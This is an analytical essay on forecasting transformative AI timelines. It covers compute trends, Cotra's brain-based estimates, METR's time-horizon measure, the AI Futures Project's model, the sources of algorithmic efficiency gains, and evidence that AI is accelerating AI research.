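*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts α at 0.093 for transformers, the design behind most current language models. With that value, ten times as much compute removes 19 percent of the avoidable error, and a hundred times as much removes 35 percent.

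But forecasters care about useful work, and predicting text is only a rough guide to that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two leading models were about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but 17 points apart on the real tasks. This is good evidence that benchmarks can mislead, but a single test can't show whether progress has stopped, because it measures only how good the models are now.

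The main doubt about the second premise is whether anyone can keep paying for data centres. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a yearly rate of eightfold. Revenue growing this fast can pay for a lot of data centres, but a few months of data are a weak basis for the 2026 rate.

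In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that training compute and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly than they have. This would slow AI progress unless AI does more of the research itself.

### Estimating the requirement from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became the best-known attempt to support the third premise. The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

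She assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over the first 32 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which was her lowest starting point. Her highest was an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during our evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Four other estimates fell between them. She gave each of the six a weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low.

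These estimates span 17 powers of ten. Even if training compute grew 4.1-fold every year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites for notable models, getting from the lowest estimate to the highest would take 28 years. The date therefore depended largely on how she weighted them.

Cotra's forecast also depended on how fast effective compute would grow. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Together, these assumptions mean effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Her median date was about 2050.

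Growth was much faster than Cotra's rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cites an estimate that methods became 2.8 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023. Together with 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, this gives almost twelvefold growth a year. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would take about 26 years to close at Cotra's rate, but just over nine at the faster rate. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040.

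Her model has one explicit step, a large enough training run. It includes every discovery that developers would need in the trend for methods. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, which speeds up the improvement of chips and methods, which in turn produces better AI. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, and that developers would probably close this gap in about three years. His model adds a second threshold, but it doesn't specify any discoveries either.

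### METR's time horizon

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the human brain and more on measurements of AI models. The most influential measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests these models. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long a human expert needs for each one. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

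A simple version of the calculation fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The table shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

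| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 210 days | Date if it doubles every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | January 2031 | April 2029 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | May 2030 | October 2028 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | December 2028 | December 2027 |

The dates differ by three years even though every row uses the same model and the same target. The choice of a working year is also arbitrary. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the time horizon he requires for automating programming, measured at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists this among the reasons his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

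Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth in the trend came easily. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the objection is weaker for the recent trend.

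A more serious problem is that the time horizon is nearing the limit of what it can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A forecaster who relies on the time horizon may be unable to follow the trend when it matters most.

### The AI Futures Project's model

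The AI Futures Project defines several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

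The model estimates the effective compute needed for the first milestone, then simulates how automation speeds up progress to later milestones. It originally based the estimate on METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the options of using AI companies' revenue or uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They prefer uplift because it is clearer what level of it would amount to an Automated Coder.

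A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder needs *U*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These values give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Each of the other rows changes one of these values.

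| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

Raising the requirement by more than half delays the date by only four months, so the third premise matters far less here than it did for Cotra in 2020. The result depends mostly on whether the doubling continues. Kokotajlo's doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He allows for exaggeration, but constant exaggeration would not explain the rise.

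All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The model's milestones are levels of performance. Lifland and colleagues don't list the discoveries that would produce an Automated Coder, so they treat them as part of the trend, as Cotra did.

### McCarthy, Moravec and the need for new ideas

The fourth premise is much older than these models. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford in the 1970s, wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

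Moravec thought the opposite, because the laboratory's computer was too slow even for simple vision. In 1974 he estimated that AI would need about 10¹² operations a second. He thought a programme on the scale of Apollo could link a million chips into a machine that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

His later forecasts assumed smaller budgets and larger requirements. By the late 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years. In the 1980s he raised the requirement to 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of his 1998 figure, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030.

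In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and exceeded 10¹³ operations a second, which met the requirement Moravec had set in the 1980s for human-level AI. No human-level AI followed, which counts against him. Moravec could fairly reply that nobody had used the machine for robotics, but anyone who had would still have lacked a good way to train a program that needed so much power. Creating a mind may also take a larger computer than running one.

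McCarthy was right that the field still lacked important ideas, but wrong that existing computers were powerful enough. No known method could produce a modern language model on anything like a PDP-10. The ideas that turned out to matter were useful mainly on fast machines, so the need for new ideas was hard to separate from the need for more computing power.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

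*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quantifies this. Earlier research had estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which changes in method were responsible.

They first took a small transformer, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older one, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs.

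Two changes explained most of the rest, because their advantage grows with the size of the run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the estimated gains were

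352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Because these gains multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms. On that basis, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total gain, and the two changes together account for 88 percent.

The transformer looks like a decisive step by this measure. Training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, so making up a factor of 352 with compute alone would have taken at least four years, and longer in practice because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. But this assumes that nobody would have found a substitute. Researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's central idea, to older networks since 2014, so someone else would probably have tried relying on it entirely within a few years.

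The figures are also less certain than they look. The largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating the results to runs many thousands of times as large. Even with that extrapolation, the total is about 6.5 times too small to match the earlier estimate. The work also stops at 2023, so it leaves out later reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. According to one estimate the work cites, their gain is equivalent to using ten times as much training compute.

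If the main result is right, gains from better methods depend on compute. Measured against an LSTM, a series of larger and larger transformers seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year, even if nobody improves the design. Much of the past progress in methods may therefore have come from growing compute, and it would slow if compute stopped growing. A forecaster who extends the two trends separately would miss this dependence.

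This dependence on scale also makes the next such step harder to recognise. An idea worth a factor of 300 in a large run may help very little in a small one, or even make a small model worse. Researchers who test ideas in small runs could therefore discard the one they need.

### Does AI still need a breakthrough?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs, because the small refinements they tested add up to so little. The kind of work that AI still does badly also supports this view. In Epoch AI's test, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Developers can easily reward a model for writing a faster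 program. It is much harder to reward it for choosing a research question that will matter in two years, so more training of the same kind may not improve those choices much.

The argument that AI doesn't need a breakthrough relies on the record of recent forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. People have repeatedly named abilities that current methods lacked, and larger models or modest changes in training then supplied them. Extending the trend also allows for future breakthroughs, as long as they keep coming at the past rate.

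The last of these arguments is the weakest for AI, because two changes account for most of the measured gains before 2023, and a trend made up of a few large steps is less dependable than one made up of many small ones. The evidence seems strong that current methods can achieve a lot in programming and other work that a computer can check. It is unclear whether AI needs a new idea to do work that nobody can check quickly.

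Even if AI needs another breakthrough, the wait could be short. Suppose AI needs one more change as important as the transformer or Chinchilla scaling. Two such changes in 11 years is a rate of 0.18 a year, which gives a 42 percent chance of another within three years. If AI made discoveries come 2.5 times as fast, the chance would be 74 percent. Two events are far too few for a reliable rate, and the next big idea may not be the one that is needed. But the example shows why forecasters now argue so much about AI that does AI research.

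### AI that does AI research

METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 to measure this effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

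Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for models from all developers was only 1.4. A company's scores will also jump when it starts training larger models, and that jump may not last.

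If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If methods normally supply half of all progress and compute grows as before, doubling the total rate requires methods to improve three times as fast. If they supply two-thirds, it requires 2.5 times.
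- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute) and the compute is fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

Her very uncertain estimate is about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. This agreement gives her estimate only limited support. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that such surveys are weak evidence, because the samples are small and people struggle to judge their own speed-up. A METR experiment reported in February measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times for programmers, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

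Randomised tests are more reliable, and METR has begun to run them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one easily measured task. It compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

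Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up AI research. If researchers spend half their time on programming and AI makes that ten times as fast, their work still takes 55 percent as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. For a tenfold speed-up overall, AI has to help with almost everything, including the choice of experiments. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. So AI was no longer confined to programming, but people still led most of the work.

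Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but think it less clear how much this will speed up progress in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Not seeing a bottleneck is only moderate evidence that there is none, since the Lance missile's engineers didn't see one either.

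Data centres matter more if AI does the research, because a company can also use its chips to run more AI researchers. Under Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute alone makes discoveries come 1.4 times as fast, and doubling AI labour as well makes them come twice as fast. Computing capacity then helps the search for missing steps, so the fourth premise depends partly on the second. But AI researchers with little experiment compute would have to test their ideas in small runs, where a change like the transformer looks least impressive.

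### How the November estimate changed the forecasts

METR's findings surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This roughly matches METR's figures, since adding 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give only 1.3. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 below 4 percent.

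They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for automation gave late 2027, and extending the staff's reports of their uplift gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027.

These dates agree well, but most of the methods start from Anthropic's data or from METR's interpretation of it. If the acceleration turned out to be temporary, nearly all the dates would be wrong. A model that assigned present conditions a probability below 4 percent also probably has something wrong with it, and keeping only the simulations that match those conditions does not fix the rest of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

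In February the same group had found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. By November it estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, so both could be right, but either one alone would have given a forecaster a very different impression from the other.

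### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

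The delay costs so little because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic can keep looking for better methods, and the postponed run can use whatever it finds. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that this model would have raised the pace of research from 1.7 to 1.8 times the old rate. Doing without it for 42 days would then cost

42 × (1 − 1.7/1.8) ≈ 2.3 days

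These inputs are illustrative and do not come from the AI Futures Project, but they show how the effect can be small. In the terms used for the aeroplane, the training run has slack. The estimate assumes that research limits progress. If the need for a larger run were the limit instead, the delay could set progress back by the full six weeks.

A restriction on using new models for research has a larger effect, because it slows the research itself and applies again to each new model. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three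 and a half to five months.

### Current forecasts compared

Published forecasts differ by decades, but much of the difference comes from what they predict and when people made them.

| Forecast | Target | Collected | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 |
| Forecasting platforms | AGI, by set criteria | 2025 | About five years away |
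| Some laboratory leaders | AGI | Early 2026 | Within one to four years |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | During 2027 |

The first four rows come from Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field for RAND early in 2026. They describe the survey as the most recent large one. A journal published it in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, before models could carry out long tasks alone. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task had already moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a new survey would very likely give a much earlier date.

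Forecasts from every method have moved in the same direction, and Sarma and colleagues consider this shared shift a stronger signal than any single forecast. They also warn that hardly any forecasts have resolved, so their accuracy is hard to check, and that people with the same training and data often disagree widely. Laboratory leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they gain when investors believe AGI is close.

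Earlier forecasts have a poor record. *Timeline of AI timelines* quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In November 2023, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. Cotra found that cautious forecasts have not always been more accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the failures partly to vague targets. Newer milestones only partly solve that problem, since outsiders may never learn, for example, whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

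The AI Futures Project's August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow down would therefore expect later dates than these forecasts give.

In August the three forecasters used the same model but weighted its parts differently. Each gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by a date in the first half of 2027, and their dates were within five months of each other. They were 90 percent sure it would arrive by April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. They largely agreed about what happens if the trend continues. The 40-year difference comes mostly from their disagreement about how long AI might take if the trend doesn't continue, for example because a step is missing.
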